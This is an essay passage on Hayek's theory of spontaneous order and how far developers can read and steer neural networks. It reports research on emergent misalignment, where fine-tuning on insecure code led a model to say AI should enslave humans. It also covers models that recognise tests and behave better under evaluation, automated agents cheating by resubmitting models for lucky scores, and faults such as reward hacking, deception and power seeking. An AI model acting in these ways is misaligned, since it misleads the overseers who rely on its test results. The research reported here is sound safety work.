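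Coarse agreement can still be useful. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched image networks to language models without any examples of captioned pictures. Their method groups each network's items into 30 clusters, pairs the clusters by their relations to one another, and refines the match. On average, 15.4% of the candidates ended up closer to an item than its true partner did. Random matching would give 50%, and CLIP, which trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs, gets 0.06%. The match was good enough to sort small pictures into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Schnaus and colleagues also found that an earlier method, designed to translate between text models (Jha and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*), did little better than chance between pictures and text.

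It is less clear that learning from a common world produces these likenesses. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found that the untrained ones were more alike (0.864 against 0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design, although Gröger and colleagues found that raw scores of this kind are inflated. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers 58 models that each learned from one kind of data, reports that the models converge towards language rather than towards a neutral picture of reality. If so, networks become alike partly because they learn distinctions that people found worth putting into words.

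### Likeness between the senses

Hayek also thought that all the senses belong to a single order. Marjieh and colleagues compared tones only with tones and tastes only with tastes, so their study does not test this. Matching pictures with captions does not test it either, because a caption is not a sensation.

In related work, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared GPT models' ratings of how strongly words relate to each sense with people's ratings. Most of the models came close to the human ratings, but even the best model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

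Smell shows the difference between knowing the words and knowing the sensations. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models such as GPT-4o reproduce the similarity judgements people made from odour words. *AromaGen* (2026) describes a harder task, in which a language model tried to identify scents from the descriptions of people who had sniffed them. Its success was limited and varied from scent to scent. The descriptions may partly explain this, since English speakers find even familiar smells hard to name.

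A more direct test of Hayek's claim would use a network trained on video and its soundtrack, without labels or text. The network would need to receive sights and sounds together so that they could acquire shared followings. Researchers could then check whether it treats high tones as more similar to bright colours than to dark ones, as people tend to do.

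## How far developers can read and steer what a network learns

Hayek thought people could learn how minds work in general but could never explain any mind in full detail. Developers are in a better position with a trained network, because they can record every activation and change any weight. In 2025 and 2026 they became fairly good at changing behaviour they could measure, but they were much worse at understanding in detail what a network does. Training still surprised them.

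### Can developers read the details?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They built a stand-in for the model out of units called features, which are easier to interpret than its neurons, and worked out which features influenced which. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

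This is an explanation in Hayek's sense, because it shows what the result depended on and what would have happened otherwise. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. They also chose the prompts themselves, and most were short, so the figure doesn't measure how much of a model's everyday work anyone can explain.

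By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. It had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but a complete account has proven difficult, so the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason for the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading the models' output. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

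Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second is trained to rebuild the list from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the list accurately, which favors informative descriptions.

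Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The model sometimes replied in Russian for no obvious reason, and the descriptions helped the researchers trace this to faulty training data. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions also suggested in more than 5% of cases that the model registered that it was being tested. On seven of those tests, the model never mentioned this in writing. The method gave the same reading in up to about 4% of ordinary conversations, so a score just above 5% is weak evidence.

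The training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true. A description also shows only what information is present at one point in the network, not how the network uses it. Anthropic has built monitors on tools of this kind, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

Some researchers now think the details are easier to read than Lindsey's team found. Most had given up on interpreting individual neurons because they seemed to do several unrelated jobs. A famous neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a much higher figure in *Neural Networks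 Are Already Clean*. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata thinks many of the apparent jumbles grew one step at a time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Hayek's theory allows for classes like this.

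The 90% depends on how much weak activity the researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. But others have reported similar findings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron responds to two inputs with little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

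The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the Goodfire results apply to models with unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the results to carry over.

If these results carry over, Barry Smith was too pessimistic in 1997 when he called a connectionist machine a black box at the level of concepts. But a list of what each neuron does does not yet explain what the neurons do together. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and a new prompt may combine them in a way nobody has studied.

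### Can they foresee what training will do?

Developers might do without the details if they could predict the general effects of training. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, shows how badly such predictions can fail. The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had finished its normal training, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI.

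The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the model's rate was about 6%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the flaws alone did not make the model hostile, and the apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered.

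Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later found a plausible mechanism by comparing the model's internal activity before and after such training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced bad behaviour, and weakening it in the altered model reduced that behaviour. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

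This does not explain why the model learned to misbehave in general rather than only when writing code. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that they could confine a model's misbehaviour to one area, but only by penalising it for changing elsewhere. The general solution fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the network and was more stable. They also mention that experts surveyed about the original experiment had failed to predict its result.

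Hayek's account of generalising through shared followings, the further impulses that two impulses both set off, makes it unsurprising that training on one behaviour affects some others. But predicting that training on deceptive code would lead to praise for tyrants requires knowing in advance that the two overlap inside the network. Hayek's principle alone doesn't supply that detail, even though the prediction is only about general behaviour.

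### Can they change what they dislike?

Developers can change a network's behaviour by altering its activations or by training it further. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues tried the first approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study with Anthropic that used two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They worked on three traits they called evil, sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

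For each trait, the researchers instructed a model to show it and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Suppose three units average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) when the model flatters and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) when it doesn't. The difference, (0.6, 0, −0.2), is a direction that stands for flattery. Adding it to the model's activations increases flattery, and subtracting it reduces flattery.

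The researchers could also use the directions to measure changes in a trait. When they trained the models on various sets of flawed data, movement along a direction correlated with how much the trait increased (0.76 to 0.97). They could also estimate from the data, before training, which sets would push a model towards a trait. This gives developers some of the foresight that Betley's experiment showed they lacked, at least for traits they have thought to look for.

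Subtracting a direction after training suppressed the trait but tended to make the model less capable. Adding the unwanted direction during training worked better, because the data then pushed the weights less in that direction. When the researchers removed the added direction afterwards, the model had mostly not acquired the trait.

In the second approach, developers change the weights through more training, and AI agents can now do much of the research into how to do this. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents one fault at a time to fix. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small open model, and used the score to plan the next attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a method failed if it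 made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original score and a perfect one. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or 75%. They used several tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which drops sharply when a method does badly on any one test. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

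| Fault | What the model did wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stated what it had reason to know was false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's group affect its answer | 60% |
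| Privacy violation | Revealed or misused personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims its source did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and, in nearly all cases, to open-ended conversations designed to provoke the fault. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed. The comparison favored the agents because they could choose the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

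The models in the table have about 2 to 7 billion weights, far fewer than leading models. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in separate runs the agents reduced all ten faults together in open models with 32 and 72 billion weights. In an early trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the unfinished version had already received some training in good behaviour, and the comparison covers only these ten faults.

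People chose the faults, the tests and the rules in this study, but not the training methods or the weights. Their influence therefore depended on how well the tests measured what they wanted, and when the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

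Many of the faults that worry safety researchers have no good test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automating safety research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Without a good test, people have to judge the work themselves, and they may miss the same mistakes.

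### Can they rule out faults they have not found?

A good score can also mislead when a model behaves differently under test. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted an internal direction associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The researchers could correct the result only because they suspected the problem and could find a direction for it, and the correction was still partial.

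In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the document, notes that the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic acknowledged, among other limitations, that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that some bad behaviour might appear only in particular circumstances and be hard to find.

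METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

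The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues write that nothing was cut and that they did not change their conclusions.

### General steering and detailed control

Developers can usefully steer a network's general character. If they have good tests for deception, they can make a model much less deceptive without knowing which weights will change. But they can't yet count on the rest of its character staying the same. Betley's model became hostile as a side effect of training on code, and nobody would have known without asking it about other subjects. To steer a model safely, developers therefore have to measure far more than the behaviour they are changing.

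Developers can set any weight to any number, but they lack detailed control because, for most behaviour, they don't know which numbers would produce it. Adding a trait direction changes the network's internal state precisely, but it shifts a general tendency and doesn't determine what the model will say next. Even single facts are hard to isolate. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

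None of these results points to a permanent barrier like the one Hayek claimed for the brain. The share of neurons that researchers could interpret rose from under 2% to about 90% in three years, though the two figures come from different models and different measures. Developers currently lack detailed control mainly because they don't understand enough of what they can already see.

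## Whether the link to Hayek makes learned AI cognition a spontaneous order

A follower of Hayek could offer a deeper explanation of why developers lack detailed control over a network, which is that what it learns is a spontaneous order, and that nobody can control such an order in detail. The argument has five steps:

1. In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek described a mind that organises itself.
2. Today's neural networks descend from that description, or at least resemble it.
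3. Anything that organises itself is a spontaneous order.
4. No designer controls a spontaneous order in detail.
5. So no designer controls in detail what an AI system learns.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers argue for parts of it, but none seems to set out the whole. Radosław Różycki comes closest in an article for Holistic News, which moves from Hayek's book to Rosenblatt's perceptron and then to language models, whose reasoning Różycki says "emerges spontaneously from data analysis". Różycki also warns against rigid regulation, but bases the warning on Hayek's economics and never argues that developers lack control over what a network learns.

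In *Spontaneous Order*, the philosopher Sternberg (2025) classes a neural network's learning as a spontaneous order, though she doesn't discuss Hayek's psychology. Her example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that began with random moves and played millions of games against itself. It became the strongest chess player in history in about nine hours, and the strongest Go player in 13 days. An earlier version of her essay, on Econlib, also lists AlphaFold2, which predicts how proteins fold.

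### The case for the argument

A network's learning rule is short and applies to every weight alike. Running it on enough data produces billions of weight values that nobody chose, along with abilities that the developers may not have expected. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, writes of "creation without understanding" and holds that nobody can derive the large-scale behaviour of these systems analytically. Anyone with the network can still find out what it does with a given input by running it, which makes the claim weaker than it sounds, but nobody decided that behaviour beforehand.

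In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek writes that we can never make a crystal by putting each atom in its place, but we can create the conditions in which the atoms will arrange themselves. The regular behaviour of the atoms determines the general character of the crystal, but where a particular atom ends up also depends on where it started and on its immediate surroundings. Training a neural network is similar. Two networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights will usually end up with similar abilities and very different weights.

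Hayek thought that many spontaneous orders are abstract, meaning that they can persist when their elements change, as long as the relations among the elements stay the same. What a network learns is abstract in much the same way. Suppose one of its hidden layers has ten units. If we list the units in a different order, and each keeps its own connections, the network will behave exactly as before. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to order ten units, so up to that many different lists of weights produce identical behaviour.

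Rosenblatt's genotypic method, which deliberately leaves the exact wiring to chance, builds in this lack of control over particulars.

Developers write the learning rule and choose the objective, but this doesn't by itself rule out a spontaneous order, because Hayek accepted that people could design all the rules of one. One of Sternberg's own examples also has a designer. The local council redesigned Exhibition Road, a busy street of museums in London, without kerbs and with few barriers, and left drivers and pedestrians to work out who would give way to whom. It hoped they would take more care and adjust to one another. Sternberg reports that a later survey observed no accidents, although cars were going 21% faster.

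Hayek also thought that relying on spontaneous forces lets us produce orders far more complex than we could arrange piece by piece, but gives us less power over their details. This is a fair description of what developers gained and gave up when they began training networks instead of writing out every step of a program.

### What ancestry and likeness can show

Rosenblatt's citation of *The Sensory Order* doesn't by itself make learned AI cognition a spontaneous order, because descent alone doesn't pass on properties. Modern chemistry descends partly from alchemy, but nobody expects chemists to turn lead into gold. If a historian discovered that Rosenblatt had never opened Hayek's book and had copied the reference from a colleague, the weights in language models would stay the same, and developers would have exactly as much control as before.

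The historical link from Hayek to AI is also weak where the argument needs it, on how the networks work. Hayek probably had more influence on Rosenblatt's view of what the perceptron was for than on how it worked, and Hayek's theory doesn't include gradient descent, which sets the weights of today's networks.

Similarity is a better basis for the argument than historical descent, because if two things share the features that produce a property, we can expect both to have it. The brain in Hayek's theory and a trained network both store knowledge in a mass of connections, which helps explain why neither is easy to interpret. But control depends more on how the connections change. Developers choose the network's target and can replace it, while nobody sets a target for the brain in Hayek's theory.

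Hayek distrusted arguments from one self-organising thing to another. People had compared societies to living bodies since ancient times, and he thought they almost always did so to defend some form of hierarchy. He agreed that both are spontaneous orders, but bodies have special properties, such as parts with fixed places, so the comparison soon becomes "more misleading than helpful". If a comparison between two things he considered spontaneous orders can mislead, we should be at least as careful about comparing one with a network that may not be a spontaneous order.

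### Three meanings of "spontaneous"

The word "spontaneous" can mean several things, and a trained network fits some of them better than others.

| What "spontaneous" means | A market | The brain in Hayek's theory | A trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody plans the details | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the most part |
| Nobody chose a purpose for the whole | Yes | Yes | No |
| The members adjust to one another, each using its own knowledge | Yes | Only if responding to a signal counts as knowledge | Only if responding to a signal counts as knowledge |

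The fact that nobody plans a trained network's details may make it a spontaneous order in one sense, but it doesn't show that nobody could control those details. Hayek thought a planner couldn't run an economy because the planner lacks the knowledge that buyers and sellers have. A network's weight holds no private knowledge, because it is a number in a file that the developer can read.

Sternberg defines a spontaneous order by the absence of a coordinator, and she applies this test strictly to everything except AI. She excludes a self-correcting thermostat because people designed it. She also excludes the work of committees, even when no member wanted the result, because the members follow an agreed procedure and are supposed to share a goal. In her words, "Neither unintended consequences nor the absence of total planning suffices".

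She also rejects the literary critic Paul Cantor's suggestion that the serialised novels of the nineteenth century were spontaneous orders. Readers reacted to each instalment for reasons of their own, but their reactions changed the book only if the novelist took them into account. Sternberg thinks a constructing mind is at work whenever somebody designates an authoritative version. In the Econlib essay, she explains that publishing or distributing a version is enough to make it authoritative.

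By these standards AlphaZero is a constructed order. Like a thermostat, it corrected itself towards a goal that its designers had set, which was winning. AlphaFold2's developers even supplied the right answers, by training it on protein structures that scientists had already worked out. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings is also constructed, like a serialised novel, because the company decides which ratings to use and which version to release. Sternberg counts the DeepMind programs as spontaneous orders because no agent arranged their components, but that criterion would also include the thermostat's readings and the camel that a committee designs.

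Sternberg does count the genre of the novel as a spontaneous order, since early novelists were not trying to found a genre and no authority decides what counts as a novel. The practice of building AI systems may be spontaneous in the same way. *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* applies the idea to this practice, describing a technology that grew through decentralised experiments, cooperation and changing norms. But this is an order among developers, and it could exist whether or not any particular network was itself a spontaneous order internally.

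### Hayek's tests applied to a trained network

Hayek's own tests for telling a grown order from a made one give a mixed result.

His question about who places the elements favours the view that a network is grown. Developers fix the number of units and their layout, but nobody assigns the weights their final values. It is less obvious that each weight responds to its own circumstances, as the elements of a grown order do. Under gradient descent, the slope for a connection is the activation of the sending unit, *a*, multiplied by an error signal, δ, at the receiving unit:

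slope = *a* × δ

In the earlier example of gradient descent, *a* was 2 and δ was −4, which gave a slope of −8. Both numbers are available at the connection, so adjusting the weight requires no other information about the network. The error signal is rather like a price, which lets a baker respond to a bad harvest without having heard of it. But a price reflects what many people want for different reasons, whereas all the error signals in a network come from a single objective.

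The test of purpose, however, suggests that a language model is a made order. Hayek writes that a made order always serves, or once served, a purpose of its maker. He preferred the word "function" for a spontaneous order, because such an order can be useful without anyone having intended it to be. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to be useful to customers. The model is not a spontaneous order just because customers can use it for their own purposes, as they can use a market, since they can also use a made object such as a hammer that way.

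Hayek also asked whose knowledge an order uses. A language model draws on what millions of people have written, and no developer knows more than a tiny part of it. In this respect it resembles a market. But people in a market keep using their knowledge as circumstances change, as when a shipper finds out which steamer has room that day. A model has only what people wrote down before its training ended, unless someone connects it to newer sources.

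Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks this difference is crucial. He values markets and science more for their ability to adapt than for what they have produced so far. He warns that centralised AI systems may not learn from new situations as decentralised orders do. On this view, a single system that advises millions of people looks more like a planner than a market.

Hayek's last test concerns the rules. Gradient descent treats every weight the same way, as the rules of a grown order should. It also works with almost any objective, much as contract law serves almost any trade. But each training run has a particular objective, and developers add training aimed at particular results, such as refusing certain requests. This is closer to the commands and assigned tasks of an organisation.

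Even if a network clearly passed every test except purpose, that would not settle much, because Hayek thought that large organisations also leave most details open. In the most complex ones, he writes, the people at the top decide little more than the general aim and who has which function. Rules that are at least partly specific to each function, together with the staff's knowledge, determine the rest. The head of a railway company doesn't decide what a guard will say to a passenger who has lost a ticket, yet the company is a made order. A developer's lack of detailed control therefore does not show that a network is a spontaneous order.

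Developers also revise their networks repeatedly. Hayek thought people could improve a spontaneous order by changing its general rules, but that isolated commands could only disrupt it. One result on steering networks seems to support him. Suppressing an unwanted trait after training tended to make a model less capable, and changing the training conditions worked better.

But Hayek's reason for opposing commands doesn't apply to networks. He thought commands would upset people's plans, which depend on knowledge that the authority doesn't have, but a network's weights have no plans to upset. And if a change makes a network worse, the developer can restore the saved file and try something else, which a government can't do with an economy.

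A trained network is therefore a mixture, grown in its particulars and made in its purpose.

### Could other people's actions produce a mind?

Smith pointed out a limit to Hayek's comparison of minds and markets. A market can arise as the unintended result of people's intentional actions. The first minds could not have arisen this way, because nobody could intend anything before minds existed.

AI systems appeared long after the first minds, so this contradiction doesn't arise for them. A woman posts a recipe for plum jam, and years later it contributes slightly to what a language model learns about fruit, sugar and how people give instructions. Neither she nor most of the other people who wrote the training text intended that. If the model acquires a mind, or something like one, it is partly the unintended result of other people's intentional actions. In that respect it is more like a market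 than the brain is in Hayek's account.

This exception to Smith's contrast is smaller than it looks. He was writing about how minds first began, and children, too, learn to speak largely from people who are talking about something else. The recipe also had no effect on any model until a company deliberately collected it with billions of other texts and trained a network on them. No participant in a market collects everyone's actions and makes a product from them. So the writers' contribution to the model may be spontaneous, like that of the novel's readers, but a company still made the model.

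### Does Hayek's limit bind developers?

The claim that no designer controls a spontaneous order in detail is stronger than what Hayek usually wrote. He held that we have *less* power over the details of such an order than over those of an order we arrange, and that over many aspects we have no power at all, or none we could use without disturbing the forces that produce the order.

Hayek's example of the crystal shows how such limits can change. In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled out the company's initials by moving 35 xenon atoms into place one at a time. A grain of salt contains roughly 10¹⁸ atoms, so nobody is going to build one this way, but the main obstacle is now the number of atoms rather than the lack of any means of moving them. Developers can already set each weight in a model, but they don't know which values would do what they want.

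Hayek claimed that no brain can fully explain anything as complex as itself. Even if he was right, this limit doesn't apply to many trained networks, which are much simpler than a brain. For example, anyone can follow how the perceptron with three association units described earlier works, even though training set its values. It is hard to tell whether the largest language models are more complex than a brain by Hayek's measure, because nobody knows how many classes either can distinguish.

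Developers also have computers and colleagues, and Hayek's argument does not rule out a larger network explaining a smaller one. Unlike economic planners, developers have complete data on the system they are trying to explain.

Developers cannot know in advance what people will ask. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 items has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of twenty items, while the observable universe contains, by common estimates, about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This lack of knowledge is the most Hayekian part of the developers' position, because what the system does will depend on circumstances known only to its users.

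But a system can be controllable even if it has too many possible inputs to check. An eight-digit pocket calculator can receive about 10¹⁶ different multiplications, and nobody has tried them all. People trust it because they know the rule it follows. Developers don't know such a rule for most of what a language model does, and some of its behaviour may have no rule short enough to be useful. Researchers would have to study the network to find out whether this is true, because Hayek's argument about brains doesn't establish it.

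Developers can also rerun training, at least with smaller models, which are cheap enough to retrain. This gives them a kind of control that doesn't depend on foresight. Suppose a player wants twenty dice all to show six. Throwing all twenty together until they do would take about 3.7 million billion throws on average. A player who keeps every six and rethrows only the other dice will need about 20 rounds. The player gets the intended result without controlling how any die falls.

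Training a network, testing it and training it again works a little like this, but the method depends on two conditions that networks don't always meet. The player must be able to see the dice, but some faults in a network have no good test. Throwing one die again must also leave the others unchanged, but training a model on insecure code made it hostile on unrelated subjects. Both problems are serious obstacles to detailed control, but neither follows from Hayek's claim about self-explanation.

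### Whether the order is good, and whether to leave it alone

Even if what a network learns is a spontaneous order that nobody controls in detail, the result is not necessarily good. A traffic jam can form without anyone designing it or wanting it. On a crowded motorway, one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a regular wave of stopped cars moves backwards through the traffic.

Hayek didn't think every order was beneficial. He writes that a society will have an order of a certain kind if most people simply prefer a larger return on their efforts to a smaller one, but that it will be beneficial only if they also observe rules about what they ought and ought not to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hayek describes languages, one of his favourite examples, as highly refined adaptations to people's needs, but adds that it would make no sense to call any of them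 optimally efficient. diZerega (2025), in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, strongly endorses studying spontaneous orders as a basis for comparing institutions, but his subject is the tensions and contradictions within and between them.

*The Sensory Order* gives an even better reason for caution. Hayek held that our senses sort events by what has gone together in the past, and that "knowledge based entirely on experience may yet be entirely false". When the old classes lead to wrong predictions, people have to break them up and form new ones. Chemists, for example, distinguish substances that look, smell and taste exactly alike, because they react differently with other substances. Hayek thought this kind of correction was the task of science, so the book from which the argument starts describes people deliberately revising an order that formed by itself.

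One of Sternberg's examples shows how a spontaneous order can become good. Cassava, a root that feeds much of the developing world, contains cyanide. Some groups discovered by accident how to prepare it safely. Because mistakes were deadly, these groups were more likely to survive and pass on their methods, and the tradition became reliable. Developers can select the good habits of an AI system with less harm by testing it before anyone depends on it.

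Lack of detailed control also doesn't mean that people should leave the system alone. Sternberg argues that interfering with a spontaneous order typically makes things worse in the long run, because individuals need freedom to act on knowledge that only they have. This may be a good argument about people such as fishermen or shopkeepers, but it gives no reason to avoid interfering with a network's weights. She also credits deep learning, "left on its own", with medical breakthroughs and with detecting fraud and spam, but people chose what those networks should detect.

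Even in society, Hayek thought the part of government that enforces general rules was indispensable in most circumstances. He compared it to a factory's maintenance squad, which keeps the machinery working without deciding what to produce. Some of his admirers doubt that the idea of spontaneous order can support even his case against planning. Cato Unbound's *The Light "Between the Lines" Is Doing All the Work* (2009) praises *The Use of Knowledge in Society* as essential to any argument for economic liberty, but concludes that Hayek's arguments from spontaneous order "just don't work" as a normative critique of economic or legal planning.

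A follower of Hayek can still oppose regulating AI companies by arguing that regulators know too little about a fast-changing industry. That argument is about the market in which the companies compete, so it would be just as strong or weak if they sold hand-written programs. Anyone who makes it also has to consider how the companies' products affect other orders. *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* warns that cheap, persuasive content can strengthen what it calls "perverse" emergent orders, such as conspiracy networks and violent militias. It recommends guardrails that rely mainly on private governance and soft law (standards that are not legally binding).

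Respect for spontaneous order can also be a reason to worry about AI systems. Koralus wants to protect the spontaneous order among people, which he thinks AI systems could damage. He fears that if people make more and more of their decisions through a few centrally controlled systems, they will have fewer chances to test those systems' assumptions against reality and learn from the results. He wants developers to build assistants that ask questions and leave the judgement to the user. In the Holistic News article, Różycki likewise favours many dispersed tools that help people use their own local knowledge over a single all-knowing system.
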